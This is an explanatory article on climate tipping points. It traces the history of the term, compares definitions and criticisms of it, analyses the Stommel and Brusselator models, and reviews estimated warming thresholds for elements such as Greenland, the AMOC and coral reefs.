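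A coarse ocean model may have the wrong physics, however. Its grid mixes water more than the real ocean does, and some researchers suspected that this false mixing created the second state. The physicist Schellnhuber (2009), in *Tipping elements in the Earth System*, reported that almost all ocean models forced with slowly varying fresh water had shown hysteresis, and that Matthias Hofmann and Rahmstorf had found it even in a model almost free of the false mixing. Their result removed one objection, but the ocean models' resemblance to Stommel's model could still mislead if they and Stommel's model left out the same stabilising process.

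### Is there a line of descent from order parameters?

Near the threshold, Stommel's ocean and Landau's magnet obey the same equation. Putting s = 0.5 + u into Stommel's equation gives

du/dt = u² − (0.25 − f)

and the magnet's equation takes the same form near its own fold, after a change of units. It is tempting to conclude that climate science inherited its thresholds from the physics of phase transitions. But every ordinary fold has this form close to the threshold, so the resemblance would exist even if Stommel had never heard of Landau. Citations and scientists' own accounts are better evidence.

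The evidence mostly suggests that the early climate models did not come from order-parameter theory. Marotzke finds no precedent for Stommel's paper, Budyko and Sellers worked from heat budgets, and Hasselmann drew an analogy with Brownian motion. Fraedrich did use the language of catastrophe theory, putting the word "catastrophes" in the title of a 1979 paper. However, *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate* describes later research on tipping points as mostly independent of that theory's results.

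Phase-transition physics contributed to climate science most clearly in Brussels, chiefly through methods for handling noise. A 1981 paper by Catherine and Grégoire Nicolis on random fluctuations and climatic transitions cites Haken's 1977 book on synergetics, Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz's textbook of statistical physics, and a book on self-organisation that Grégoire Nicolis wrote with the chemist Ilya Prigogine. Prigogine had won a Nobel Prize for work on systems kept away from equilibrium by flows of energy or matter. The paper's climate model was still a heat budget with ice-albedo feedback. The 1988 paper on carbon dioxide cites neither Haken nor Landau, but it does cite a study of optical devices with two stable states.

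Other researchers brought the same mathematics from different fields. Thompson and Sieber (2010), in *Predicting climate tipping points*, treat the climate as a dynamical system that loses energy, like those engineers study in mechanics. They list 18 typical ways, called bifurcations, in which such a system can change when one parameter varies slowly. They class eight of these, including the fold, as "dangerous" because the system jumps to a distant state. They also derive critical slowing down without reference to magnets, from feedbacks that cancel one another at nearly all these bifurcations.

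Schellnhuber is the most plausible personal link, as a theoretical physicist who founded the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and helped establish the term "tipping element". In a 2019 interview in the University of Regensburg's magazine Blick in die Wissenschaft, he recalls doing his doctorate in the theory of solids, working first on spin waves (ripples in the alignment of atomic magnets) and then on electrons in a magnetic field. His supervisor, Gustav Obermair, invited lecturers on complex systems, who often discussed Prigogine's ideas.

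In 1981 Schellnhuber moved to Santa Barbara, where programmes on nonlinear dynamics brought in Mitchell Feigenbaum, David Ruelle and Benoit Mandelbrot, who worked on chaos and fractals. He says these subjects "infected" him. The profile *Professor Dr Hans Joachim Schellnhuber* from the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy, lists his work from this period on electrons in almost periodic and fractal fields. Back in Germany, he studied the fractal shapes of the Wadden Sea's tidal flats, which led him to environmental research.

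Schellnhuber does not name Haken in that account. In a passage on complex systems in his memoir, *Selbstverbrennung* (2015), he singles out a 1967 paper by the mathematician Stephen Smale, which showed that simple equations can produce motion that is practically impossible to predict. As a physicist who worked on spin waves, Schellnhuber almost certainly knew Landau's theory, but by his own account he turned to complex systems through Prigogine and chaos.

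Schellnhuber's 2009 introduction compares the climate to a face. Stretching a face or reflecting it in a distorting mirror leaves it recognisable, but a "singular" transformation, which adds, removes or replaces a feature, makes a new one. Schellnhuber asks whether global warming will change the planet in this way. The image is closer to Whitney's and Thom's work on singularities than to Landau's free energy, and it contains no order parameter. The analogy explains why some changes matter more than others, but it does not help to locate a threshold.

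### The Atlantic as a synergetic system

*Self-Organization of Ocean Circulation* (2026) makes the connection to Haken explicit, arguing that ocean models have always used his slaving principle, though modellers didn't call it that. The models step four quantities forward in time (the two horizontal components of the current, temperature and salinity) and calculate density, pressure and vertical motion from them. The paper therefore calls the first four quantities order parameters and the others slaved.

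Calling the ocean model's four quantities order parameters stretches Haken's term a long way. Haken's order parameters are few and stand out only near an instability. The four quantities have separate values in every grid cell, so there may be millions of values, and the division between these quantities and the rest is the same whether or not a threshold is near. That division comes from assumptions about how sea water behaves, such as that its pressure depends on the weight of the water above. Calling temperature an order parameter does not reduce the number of equations the model has to solve.

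The paper also represents the circulation with the Brusselator, a model of a chemical reaction from Prigogine's group. Here x stands for the energy of the currents and y for the stored energy they can draw on:

dx/dt = A + x²y − Bx − x

dy/dt = Bx − x²y

The constant A is the supply of energy to the currents, and B sets how fast they build up the store. The x²y term releases stored energy in bursts. The steady state, x = A and y = B/A, becomes unstable when B exceeds A² + 1, and the energies then oscillate.

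To imitate a rush of meltwater, the paper lowers A from 2.0 to 1.0 and B from 5.5 to 2.1 over 15 model years. The currents weaken, which the paper takes as a demonstration that the AMOC could reach a tipping point. But the threshold for B falls from 5 to 2 at the same time, so the model is in its oscillating regime both before and after. If A and B fall in step, it stays in that regime throughout. The currents weaken because the experiment halves their energy supply, and they would recover if the supply did. The Brusselator has only one steady state for any A and B, so it has no second, collapsed state and no hysteresis. It also has no salt, so it cannot contain the feedback that produces the threshold in Stommel's two-box model.

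The paper acknowledges some of these limits. It describes the Brusselator as a way to interpret more complex models, not to make predictions, and says that synergetics offers no practical tools for ocean modelling. The analogy seems better suited to eddies, which do release stored energy in bursts and for which the paper reports a good match with simulations and observations. For the overturning circulation, the analogy adds terminology to what climate scientists had already worked out from heat and salt.

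## How did the term "tipping element" arise, and what does it mean?

The mathematics of thresholds entered climate science through work on oceans and heat budgets, but the word "tipping" came from American sociology. In 1957 the political scientist Morton Grodzins described how white families stayed in a neighbourhood while only a few Black families moved in, then left in large numbers once the Black share passed a certain level. The word evoked a balanced object that topples when someone adds a little weight. The economist Thomas Schelling built a mathematical model of the process in 1971. Franzke et al. (2022) note in *Perspectives on tipping points in integrated models* that later data do not fully support the model, though it remains popular.

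The journalist Malcolm Gladwell popularized the phrase in the book *The Tipping Point* (2000). Gladwell had come across it in epidemiology, where it meant the moment when a virus starts to spread explosively. The environmental news site Grist quotes Gladwell's first reaction: "Wow, what if everything has a tipping point?" Gladwell then looked for such moments in business, advertising and social policy.

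### From Stockholm to the 2008 paper

In *Eines Morgens in Stockholm*, the journalist Axel Bojanowski describes how the phrase "tipping point" reached the climate debate, partly from memory and partly from Schellnhuber's memoir. On 26 August 2004, at a science forum in Stockholm, Schellnhuber spoke about the "Achilles heels" of the Earth and showed a world map of regions where warming might set off irreversible upheavals. A BBC journalist asked for plainer language. Schellnhuber had just read Gladwell's book and applied its idea to the climate on the spot. That evening BBC News ran a story headlined "Earth warned on tipping points".

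Bojanowski, now a critic of the concept, presents this as its origin, but other researchers had used the phrase earlier. In *The Achilles' Heels of the Earth System* (2004), published that April, Will Steffen and colleagues gave the drying of the Aral Sea as an example of a system reaching a tipping point. Franzke et al. trace the phrase to the climate scientist James Hansen's statement to the US Congress in 1988, though they cite a text he wrote twenty years later. The Stockholm talk mattered mainly because it publicised the phrase. By November, Times Higher Education's *John Schellnhuber* (2004) had reported his warning that scientists knew too little about 12 environmental "tipping points", including the North Atlantic current and the Asian monsoon.

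In February 2005 about 200 researchers met at the British weather service in Exeter for a conference called Avoiding Dangerous Climate Change. One of its aims was to better understand how likely tipping points were. Tony Blair, then prime minister, wrote the foreword to the proceedings and put climate change on the agenda of that summer's G8 summit. The climate researcher Mike Hulme later said that the conference had served the government's political purposes and changed how the public discussed climate change. In December Hansen told the American Geophysical Union that the world stood on the precipice of tipping points "beyond which there is no redemption".

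Between these two events, 36 researchers met at the British Embassy in Berlin to decide which parts of the climate system belonged on the list. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research describes the workshop in a press release, *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system*, and the British climate scientist Tim Lenton, who led the work with Schellnhuber, looks back on it in *Tipping points and the Earth's system*. The group drew on abrupt changes in the Earth's past, abrupt shifts in some model projections, and what researchers understood about feedbacks. The workshop helped refine the list, which ended up with about ten candidates. Lenton recalls that other colleagues derided the group as alarmist.

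Lenton, Schellnhuber and five others published their review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2008. They conceded that few of the candidates had convincingly established tipping points. They justified the review partly by citing "increasing political demand to define and justify binding temperature targets".

Bojanowski objects that the paper was a "Perspective", a type of article that assesses a problem without having to report new findings, and that Schellnhuber could submit it as a newly elected member of the academy. This is a fair warning against treating the paper as a discovery, but Schellnhuber did not present it as one. He compared it to a small report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews existing research. Bojanowski also wrongly counts Johan Rockström as one of the paper's seven authors.

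### The 2008 definition

The new term separated the thing that tips from the value at which it tips. Lenton and the co-authors required an element to be at least about 1,000 kilometres across and assumed that the influences on it could be combined into a single control, ρ. It is a tipping element if ρ has a critical value, ρ_crit, such that

|F(ρ ≥ ρ_crit + δρ | T) − F(ρ_crit | T)| ≥ F̂ > 0

F is a crucial feature of the system, such as the volume of an ice sheet or the strength of a current. T is the observation period, and δρ is a small increase in the control. The first term is the feature's value at time T if the control exceeds the critical value by at least δρ, and the second is its value at T if the control equals the critical value. The difference must be at least F̂, the smallest change that counts as qualitative.

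The one-variable version of Stommel's ocean model shows why the definition needs δρ and T. The control is the freshwater forcing f, and at its critical value of 0.25 the flow is 0.5. If f is 0.26, the flow falls from 0.5 to zero in about 14 time units and then reverses. If f is 0.2501, the same fall takes about 155 time units, and the flow is still 0.498 after 20. Both values of f are past the threshold, but an observer who watched for 20 time units would see the system tip only in the first case. The inequality holds with δρ = 0.01, T = 20 and F̂ = 0.5.

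Because T can be long, the change need not be abrupt. An ice sheet that takes many centuries to melt satisfies the inequality, and so does a current that stops in decades. The formula also compares states only at and above the critical value, so it does not require that the change persist when the control goes back down. In Landau's magnet without a field, for example, cooling the iron from a = 0 to a = −0.01 raises its magnetisation from 0 to 0.1 (for b = 1), which is ten times the change in the control. Warming the iron again removes the magnetisation without hysteresis.

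The control parameter can also be the speed of a change, so the definition includes rate-induced tipping. Lenton called the definition "deliberately broad and inclusive" in ENN's *Tipping Points In Earth System, Not Always Smooth*, written while the paper was under review.

The definition may be broader than that description suggests. Suppose a feature F responds in proportion to the control ρ, with F = 2ρ. Raising ρ by 0.1 then raises F by 0.2 from any starting value. If F̂ is 0.2, the inequality holds and any value of ρ can serve as the critical one, although the system has no threshold. The requirement that the change be qualitative excludes this system, but a researcher has to decide which changes qualify. That is easy for a current that reverses and much harder for a feature that declines steeply but smoothly.

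Lenton and the co-authors then added three conditions to pick out the elements that mattered for policy:

- Decisions that people take within a "political time horizon" of about 100 years must be able to determine whether the system reaches its critical value. The crossing itself may come later, if those decisions have already committed the system to it.
- The time until the crossing plus the time T until the qualitative change appears must fit within an "ethical time horizon" of about 1,000 years.
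- Many people must care what happens to the system, because it affects how the whole Earth system works, because it affects human welfare, or because it has value in itself as a unique part of the living world.

These conditions can affect whether a slow system qualifies. If an ice sheet crossed its threshold a century from now and took 5,000 years to disappear, its complete loss would fall outside the second horizon. The ice sheet could still qualify if a researcher set F̂ at the loss of a tenth of the ice and that much melted within 900 years of the crossing. Under the third condition, whether a system qualifies depends partly on what people value, so two systems with the same physics could be classified differently. A reader interested only in the physics can drop all three conditions and keep the inequality.

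### Two later wordings and the charge of "constant alarm"

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report defines a tipping point as a "critical threshold beyond which a ...". Like the 2008 definition, this does not require the change to be abrupt or irreversible. The IPCC also does not require a feedback. Under the definition in the 2023 Global Tipping Points report, a tipping point occurs once a change has passed a threshold and keeps itself going, with substantial and widespread effects. That definition expressly allows slow or reversible changes.

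The IPCC defines a tipping point as a threshold, while in the Global Tipping Points wording it is an event. Börner and Dijkstra think that mixing the two misleads people about timing. A sudden bend in a record shows when the system began to change quickly, which may be long after it crossed the threshold.

Bjorn Stevens, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg, has objected to such broad definitions. In remarks to the newspaper *Die Zeit*, quoted by Bojanowski, he said that the Potsdam researchers used a private and much weaker definition that included less abrupt and even reversible changes. He argued that using it leads people to find tipping points everywhere and results in constant alarm. He denied that the Hamburg institute was playing down the risk and said it simply cared more about clarity.

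Stevens is right about what the 2008 definition admits, since the inequality alone excludes little, as the proportional system above shows. The objection is weaker against the Global Tipping Points wording, which requires change to perpetuate itself. A system that merely follows its forcing does not meet that requirement. For this reason, the 2025 report from the University of Exeter excludes Arctic summer sea ice, which was on the 2008 list.

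Two of Stevens's colleagues in Hamburg have raised a different doubt, also according to Bojanowski. Jochem Marotzke said that researchers should first make sure that such nonlinear changes exist, because in Marotzke's experience they become less visible as models become more complex. Martin Claussen said that research was not yet advanced enough to speak of generally accepted future tipping elements. A better definition would not resolve these doubts, because they concern whether real systems meet any definition. The stability of complex models would not resolve them either if those models are more stable than the real climate.

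### The argument that the term confuses

In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers chose the phrase partly to create urgency, that it describes the science badly, and that it doesn't lead to action. They do not deny that ice sheets or the AMOC could change drastically.

Kopp and colleagues first object that the phrase "tipping point" covers too much. Researchers now apply it to the loss of the Amazon forest, mass migration, the price of clean energy and food waste. The 2025 Exeter report says that the spread of solar panels, electric vehicles and climate lawsuits can be self-amplifying, and calls for "positive tipping points". Kopp and colleagues doubt that one framework can teach us much about such different systems. Gladwell's tipping points were both abrupt and self-sustaining, but the loss of an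 ice sheet is self-sustaining without being abrupt on a human timescale. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice seems to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying.

Kopp and colleagues also object to the word "point", which suggests a single value of the forcing beyond which change is certain. In at least one climate model, the AMOC collapses in some runs and survives in others under identical greenhouse gas emissions. They reason that if a threshold exists, runs with the same forcing ought to behave the same way, and conclude that the AMOC may have bifurcations without a critical value of the forcing.

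This is a good argument against quoting one temperature as the point of no return, but a weaker one against thresholds in general. The forcing can have a critical value even if it doesn't alone determine when the system tips. Random weather differs between the runs and can tip one but not another, just as noise can tip Stommel's ocean at f = 0.20, below the fold at 0.25.

They also argue that fear attracts attention but does not reliably lead people to act, and that governments tend to act after a visible disaster. Kopp told Grist that nobody will ever announce that "today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing". People may also confuse tipping points with the 1.5 °C limit in the Paris Agreement, which negotiators chose as a policy target. If the public expects a catastrophe at 1.5 °C and sees none as the world passes it, scientists may lose credibility.

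Kopp and colleagues put forward several of these points as hypotheses, and direct evidence is thin. They cite a survey in which the British public knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general and had more doubts that society could respond to them. They also cite an experiment in which researchers gave one group a prediction of steady change and another a prediction with tipping points. The two groups did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was, which suggests that the tipping-point framing had little benefit but did no measurable harm.

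They propose that researchers state separately whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying, instead of bundling these traits together. Researchers could speak of "potential surprises" in public, and use "outcomes with unknown likelihood and high impact" in planning.

### The defenders' replies

Lenton told Grist that the criticism misrepresented years of effort to clarify the term and could mislead readers into thinking tipping points don't exist. He also said that, in his experience, the idea helps people understand the risks. Thomas Stocker, a Swiss climate scientist who had told *Die Zeit* that the evidence on thresholds was still too thin for firm statements, nevertheless joined Lenton and others to write *Reflecting on the Science of Climate Tipping Points* (2024). The paper starts from the premise that scientists and the public have come to perceive tipping points in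 diverging ways.

A fuller reply came in 2026 from Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, with Lenton among them. They require three properties: feedbacks that amplify change, a threshold, and persistence. They express the first as a loop gain g, the size of the further change that one unit of change causes after going once round the feedback loop:

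Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t)

If the gain g is above 1, each round of feedback is larger than the last and the change sustains itself. If g is below 1, the rounds shrink and the total change is 1/(1 − g) times the initial one. Abrams and colleagues report that 1 °C of Arctic warming removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of sea ice, and that this loss warms the region by a further 0.3 to 0.5 °C. The gain is then 0.3 to 0.5, so the feedback turns 1 °C of warming into 1.4 to 2 °C, a strong but limited amplification. They therefore say that Arctic sea ice may not qualify as a tipping element, because it may lack the required threshold and persistence.

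They use "persistence" to mean that the system does not return by itself when the forcing falls back to the value at which it tipped. Taken strictly, this requirement excludes the cooling magnet and other reversible changes that the 2008 inequality allowed, so it answers much of Stevens's objection. But it is not quite consistent with their own definition, which calls the changes only "often difficult-to-reverse".

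One reply to the complaint about a single point is that most thresholds are surfaces. A system with two controls has a threshold that is a curve, and a third control makes it a surface. The Amazon's stability depends on temperature, rainfall, the length of the dry season and deforestation, among other things. The forest might survive the loss of half its trees in one climate and collapse after losing a fifth in another. This view drops the 2008 assumption of a single combined control and explains why published thresholds for one element can disagree. It does not account for chance, since two runs with identical forcing can end differently even though they are in the same position relative to the threshold.

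### A test against a linear response

Börner and Dijkstra go further and define only the tipping event, without requiring anyone to find the threshold. They define it as "a persistent nonlinear transition driven by a self-amplifying feedback process". They leave out abruptness because it depends on the timescale chosen for comparison, and irreversibility because a slow system can look irreversible even if it has no threshold.

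Their simplest linear model shows how. The state x follows the forcing F with a delay set by the inertia m, where x\* is the resting state and β the sensitivity:

m dx/dt = −(x − x\*) + βF(t)

Suppose m = 20 years, β = 1 and x\* = 0, and the forcing F rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 50 years, then falls back to 0 over the next 50. At F = 0.5, x is 0.21 on the way up and 0.68 on the way down, and when the forcing is back at zero x is still 0.34. A plot of x against F forms a loop like the one hysteresis produces, but the system has only one equilibrium state and would return to it if left alone.

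They therefore use a linear model of this kind as the null hypothesis. The researcher fits it to the record and measures how far the system departs from it. For a tipping event, the model must fit before the transition and fail during and after it, and a linear model with a new resting state must fit the later part of the record. The new regime must last at least as long as the transition did. Finally, the researcher must show that a known positive feedback accounts for the size and speed of the departure. Without this last requirement, the test would be purely statistical and could count bends in a curve that nobody can explain.

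They tried the test on the Community Earth System Model, a climate model with about ten million variables. Its circulation oscillates, so they replaced the simplest model with a linear one that can also oscillate. They fitted this linear model to a run with intermediate emissions, in which the AMOC weakened and recovered, and applied it unchanged to a run with high emissions. In that run, the AMOC ended up more than 5 sverdrups (million cubic metres of water per second) weaker than the linear model predicted, and it stayed weak. Other work on the same climate model had traced such a collapse to the salt-advection feedback, so they classed this one as tipping.

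A second set of runs, with more fresh water entering the Atlantic, was harder to classify. A fast rise in carbon dioxide weakened the circulation, but a slow rise over centuries strengthened it. A linear model with oscillations lasting decades misclassified the runs, while one with oscillations lasting centuries classified all four correctly, two as tipping and two as not. Börner and Dijkstra acknowledge that a poorly chosen linear model can produce false alarms and miss tipping events.

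That is a serious difficulty for real observations. In the simulations, some runs tipped and others did not, so researchers could look for a linear model that distinguished them. The real Atlantic has only one history, and the direct record of its overturning is much too short to reveal an oscillation lasting centuries. The test also works only in hindsight. If a collapse took a hundred years, researchers would need to watch the new state for at least another hundred before concluding that the AMOC had tipped.

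## At what level of warming are the elements thought to tip?

Governments have to choose climate targets before they can know whether an element has tipped. They usually ask for the temperature at which each element is expected to tip, in degrees of global warming above the preindustrial level. Researchers estimate these temperatures from model runs and past climates, and use their own judgement to combine the results.

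### How researchers arrive at a number

Greenland is one of the best-studied cases. A modeller can hold a simulated ice sheet at a fixed level of warming for thousands of model years, see whether it settles at a smaller size or melts away, and repeat the run with a little more warming. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) compares several such studies. Three put the threshold at about 1.5 °C, 1.6 °C (range 0.8 to 3.2 °C) and 2.7 °C. A fourth, which let the ice sheet and the atmosphere affect each other, had no threshold for complete collapse, but some of the loss became irreversible once the ice sheet had shrunk enough to raise sea level by 3.5 metres, which corresponds to about 2 to 2.5 °C of warming.

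Past climates provide a check on estimated tipping thresholds. During a long warm period about 420,000 to 395,000 years ago, when the world may have been up to 2 °C warmer than pre-industrial levels, sea level was 6 to 13 metres higher than today and much of Greenland's ice had probably gone. In the last warm period before ours, which peaked at up to about 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels, the ice sheet only partly collapsed. Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues (2025), in *Status of Earth system tipping points*, attribute the difference mainly to how long the warmth lasted. The comparison with today is loose because the Earth's orbit was different and the same global average temperature came with a different regional pattern of warming.

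No formula combines this evidence into a single threshold, so the 2022 team relied for the final step on what it described as subjective expert judgement. Its best estimate for Greenland was 1.5 °C, with a range of 0.8 to 3 °C.

For ocean currents and forests, researchers often search existing climate projections for abrupt shifts and note the level of global warming at which each occurs. In the generation of models the 2022 team relied on most, the AMOC collapsed in three runs of one model at 1.4 to 1.9 °C and in two runs of another at 2.2 to 2.5 °C. In the other models it declined gradually.

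A temperature read off this way can be too high. If a simulated world warms by 0.2 °C per decade and the circulation takes 50 years to collapse, the world will be 1 °C warmer at the end of the collapse than at the threshold. The estimate can also be too low if a chance fluctuation tipped the system before it reached its threshold.

### The 2008 and 2009 estimates

The 2008 review that defined tipping elements based its warming thresholds on the literature and a Berlin workshop of 36 experts. It put the threshold at 1–2 °C for Greenland, 3–4 °C for the Amazon, and 3–5 °C for both the AMOC and West Antarctica. These figures are relative to the 1980–1999 average, so comparing them with later estimates requires adding about 0.5 °C.

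The review's team also sent a questionnaire to 193 scientists, and 52 replied. It asked them to compare pairs of elements and judge which was more sensitive to warming and which had the less certain physics. Respondents chose the elements they knew, so many comparisons had only a handful of answers. The questionnaire produced a rough ranking but not the temperature estimates.

The same questionnaire, which respondents completed between October 2005 and April 2006, also asked for probabilities. *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, 2009) reports the probabilities that 43 scientists gave. The two papers cover different parts of one survey, although Bojanowski treats them as separate surveys and describes the second as a more restrained sequel.

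Each expert gave a lower and an upper probability, which Kriegler and colleagues explain in terms of betting. An expert whose range is 0.2 to 0.7 for the Greenland ice sheet starting to melt irreversibly would pay at most 20 cents for a bet that pays one dollar if this happens, and would sell the bet for no less than 70 cents. The experts gave ranges for three levels of warming above the temperature in 2000: less than 2 °C, 2–4 °C and more than 4 °C. They judged whether warming up to 2200 would trigger the change, even if the change itself took much longer.

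A third of the experts' probability ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1, so many experts were close to saying they did not know. The lower end of the range was zero in 71 per cent of cases for low warming, 33 per cent for medium warming and 10 per cent for high warming. For medium warming, most experts still put the chance of triggering the loss of Greenland's ice, and of the Amazon forest, at 10 per cent or more.

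Kriegler and colleagues then calculated the chance of triggering at least one of five events: the four main candidates and a shift towards more persistent El Niño conditions in the Pacific. Their cautious lower bounds were zero for low warming, 0.16 for medium and 0.56 for high. Giving equal weight to all the experts in a field raised these to 0.10, 0.36 and 0.69. The upper bounds were close to 1 in nearly every case, so the calculation shows only that the risk is not small.

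A combined figure like this sounds more alarming than the separate probabilities behind it, because five independent events with a 10 per cent chance each give a 41 per cent chance that at least one happens. Both later assessments also class one of the five, the El Niño system, as unlikely to have a tipping point. Kriegler and colleagues acknowledge that scientists worried about tipping may have been more willing to answer the survey. The 2022 team said an updated survey was overdue.

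### The 2022 and 2025 assessments

Armstrong McKay and colleagues drew on more than 200 papers for their 2022 study, according to the Earth Commission's *Risk of passing multiple climate tipping points escalates above 1.5°C global warming* (2022). They listed nine "global core" elements, which affect the whole Earth system, and seven "regional impact" elements, which matter mainly to the people and species that depend on them.

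Armstrong McKay et al. (2022) called tipping "possible" once warming passes the bottom of an element's range and "likely" once it passes the best estimate. By that rule, six elements become likely to tip between 1.5 and 2 °C: the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, warm-water corals, abruptly thawing permafrost, sea ice in the Barents Sea, and the sinking of water in the subpolar gyre, a circulating current south of Greenland. This "likely" is weaker than the IPCC's, which requires a probability of at least two in three. If the best estimate is near the middle of the evidence, the probability of tipping at that temperature is closer to one in two.

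The second Global Tipping Points report (2025) updated several of these figures. The table gives the estimates in degrees Celsius above the preindustrial level. The report puts present warming at about 1.4 °C.

| Element | 2008 | 2022: best estimate (range) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5–2.5 | 1.5 (0.8–3.0) | range 0.8–3.4 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 3.5–5.5 | 1.5 (1.0–3.0) | around 1.5 |
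| AMOC | 3.5–5.5 | 4.0 (1.4–8.0) | around 2.0, very uncertain |
| Subpolar gyre | not listed | 1.8 (1.1–3.8) | around 1.5 |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5–4.5 | 3.5 (2.0–6.0) | 1.5–2.0 with deforestation |
| Warm-water corals | not listed | 1.5 (1.0–2.0) | 1.2 (1.0–1.5) |

Estimates of the thresholds are often said to have fallen as the science has improved. This is clearest for West Antarctica, where the best estimate is now at least 2 °C lower than in 2008. By 2022 researchers had seen the grounding lines of several glaciers there retreat quickly. The grounding line of Thwaites Glacier was moving inland by about a kilometre a year, and in one model part of the ice sheet collapsed under sustained warming of only 1 °C.

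The 2022 assessment also allowed tipping to take about 10,000 years, whereas the 2008 definition allowed about 1,000. Ice melts more slowly when warming is only just past the threshold, so a lower temperature can qualify as the threshold when the time limit is longer.

The best estimate of the AMOC's threshold hardly changed between 2008 and 2022, but its range became more than three times as wide. The 2025 report is inconsistent about the threshold. Its chapter on the state of the science repeats an earlier description of it as uncertain and dependent on the path of warming, while Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* says it is likely to lie around 2 °C. Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies* does not rule out that the AMOC has already passed it. These statements are compatible only if "around 2 °C" is a very loose estimate.

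The two Amazon estimates are not directly comparable, because the 2022 estimate of 3.5 °C was for warming alone, while the 2025 range assumes that people also keep clearing the forest. The upper end of Greenland's range rose because, in a new simulation, the ice sheet melted almost completely only at 3.2 to 3.4 °C.

The estimates also rest on unequal amounts of research. *Uneven attention to climate tipping points*, a 2026 study of 20,736 publications, reports that research has concentrated on Greenland and the AMOC. Abrupt permafrost thaw and the subpolar gyre have received much less attention, although their estimated thresholds are among the lowest.

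### Have the corals already tipped?

The 2025 report's most prominent finding was that warm-water corals are now crossing their tipping point. When the water gets too hot, corals expel the algae that feed them, turn white and often die. Each reef has its own limit, but a single marine heatwave can push reefs across a thousand kilometres or more past their limits.

The estimate had not changed since the 2023 report, by which time warming had already passed 1.2 °C. In *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (2025), Melanie McField, Paul Pearce-Kelly and Rosa Maria Roman-Cuesta explain why they made the claim only in 2025. The year 2024 had been more than 1.5 °C warmer than preindustrial times, they now expected long-term warming to reach that level within a decade, and a bleaching event from 2023 to 2025 had exposed over 80 per cent of the world's reefs to dangerous heat. They also say that not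 everything is lost and that reefs will respond at different speeds.

The announcement was therefore based on a firmer judgement about where the climate was heading and on severe observed damage, not on a newly measured threshold. Corals exposed to bleaching-level heat also do not always die, and some recover after bleaching.

The report also says reefs are more than 99 per cent certain to tip if warming stabilises at 1.5 °C. That follows almost automatically from placing the top of the range at 1.5 °C. The 2022 range ran up to 2 °C, and 1.5 °C was only its best estimate. The IPCC's projection that 70 to 90 per cent of reefs would be lost at 1.5 °C supports the general conclusion, but not a figure as precise as 99 per cent.

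Some evidence suggests that coral reefs may be less vulnerable to warming than estimated. In laboratory tests, many Indo-Pacific corals passed on enough heat tolerance for their descendants to cope with warming of roughly 1 to 1.7 °C. Global Tipping Points (2025) reports this result but keeps its estimate because nobody has confirmed the result on real reefs, where pollution and overfishing add to the stress. It also reports a review by Klein and colleagues, who found that researchers disproportionately cite the methods that predict the worst losses.

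### The critics and the replies

The Belgian ice-sheet modeller Philippe Huybrechts told the newspaper *NZZ* that the 2022 paper was politically coloured. According to Bojanowski, Huybrechts said that the IPCC words its reports more carefully so that it doesn't have to revise them five years later. The IPCC had indeed been more cautious about Greenland, finding only limited evidence of irreversible loss below 3 °C, whereas the paper's best estimate of the threshold was 1.5 °C.

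But Huybrechts co-authored the modelling study that gave a Greenland threshold of about 1.5 °C, so the dispute is mainly over how firmly to state such a number. The IPCC, despite its caution, has also revised its assessments. *Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales* points out that IPCC reports have repeatedly raised the estimated likelihood of large-scale discontinuities.

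Thomas Stocker had told *Die Zeit* that the evidence was too thin for firm statements. He also worried that tipping points attract coverage because they are vivid, and that this puts the credibility of science at risk. The 2022 paper partly supports his point about the evidence, since it assigns low confidence to its thresholds for the AMOC, the Amazon and several other elements. Headlines that count how many tipping points the world will pass can easily leave out that uncertainty.

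Jochem Marotzke has found that nonlinear changes fade as models become more complex. Asked in 2020 which tipping point was the most worrying, Marotzke answered "none". The 2022 team replies that today's models are not realistic in the relevant respects. The IPCC itself judged that they tend to make the AMOC too stable, and most leave out the meltwater from Greenland, though these flaws don't show that a threshold exists.

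### Why a threshold is not a date

To estimate when an element will reach its threshold, a forecaster must also know how fast the world will warm. Policies in place in 2022 implied about 2.6 °C of warming by 2100, with a range of 1.9 to 3.7 °C. Under those policies, the world might reach 3.5 °C, the best estimate of the Amazon's threshold, late this century, next century or never.

The wide ranges are just as much of a problem. Greenland's 2022 range spans 2.2 °C, and at a quarter of a degree per decade, that much warming takes almost 90 years. The time from crossing a threshold to collapse also varies greatly. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that Greenland's ice would take about 10,000 years to disappear, and at least 1,000 even under strong warming, while water in the subpolar gyre could stop sinking within about ten years.

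This delay also means that a system can survive a brief overshoot, a period in which the forcing exceeds the threshold and then falls back. Stommel's ocean, in its one-variable form, shows how. Suppose the freshwater forcing has risen slowly to the threshold of 0.25, and the salinity difference s has settled at 0.5. The forcing then jumps to a level a above the threshold, stays there for a time t, and drops to a level b below it. At the lower forcing, the unstable state lies at s = 0.5 + √b. If s has not yet reached that value, the forward flow recovers. The longest safe overshoot is

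t = arctan(√(b/a)) / √a

With a = 0.01 and b = 0.05, the forcing can safely stay above the threshold for 11.5 time units, while the flow would take about 14 to stop. If the overshoot is five times as large, the safe time falls to 3.5 units. If the forcing returns only to 0.01 below the threshold, the safe time for the smaller overshoot is 7.9 units. If it returns exactly to the threshold, there is no safe time, because s keeps growing. The formula leaves out random weather, which could tip the system sooner.

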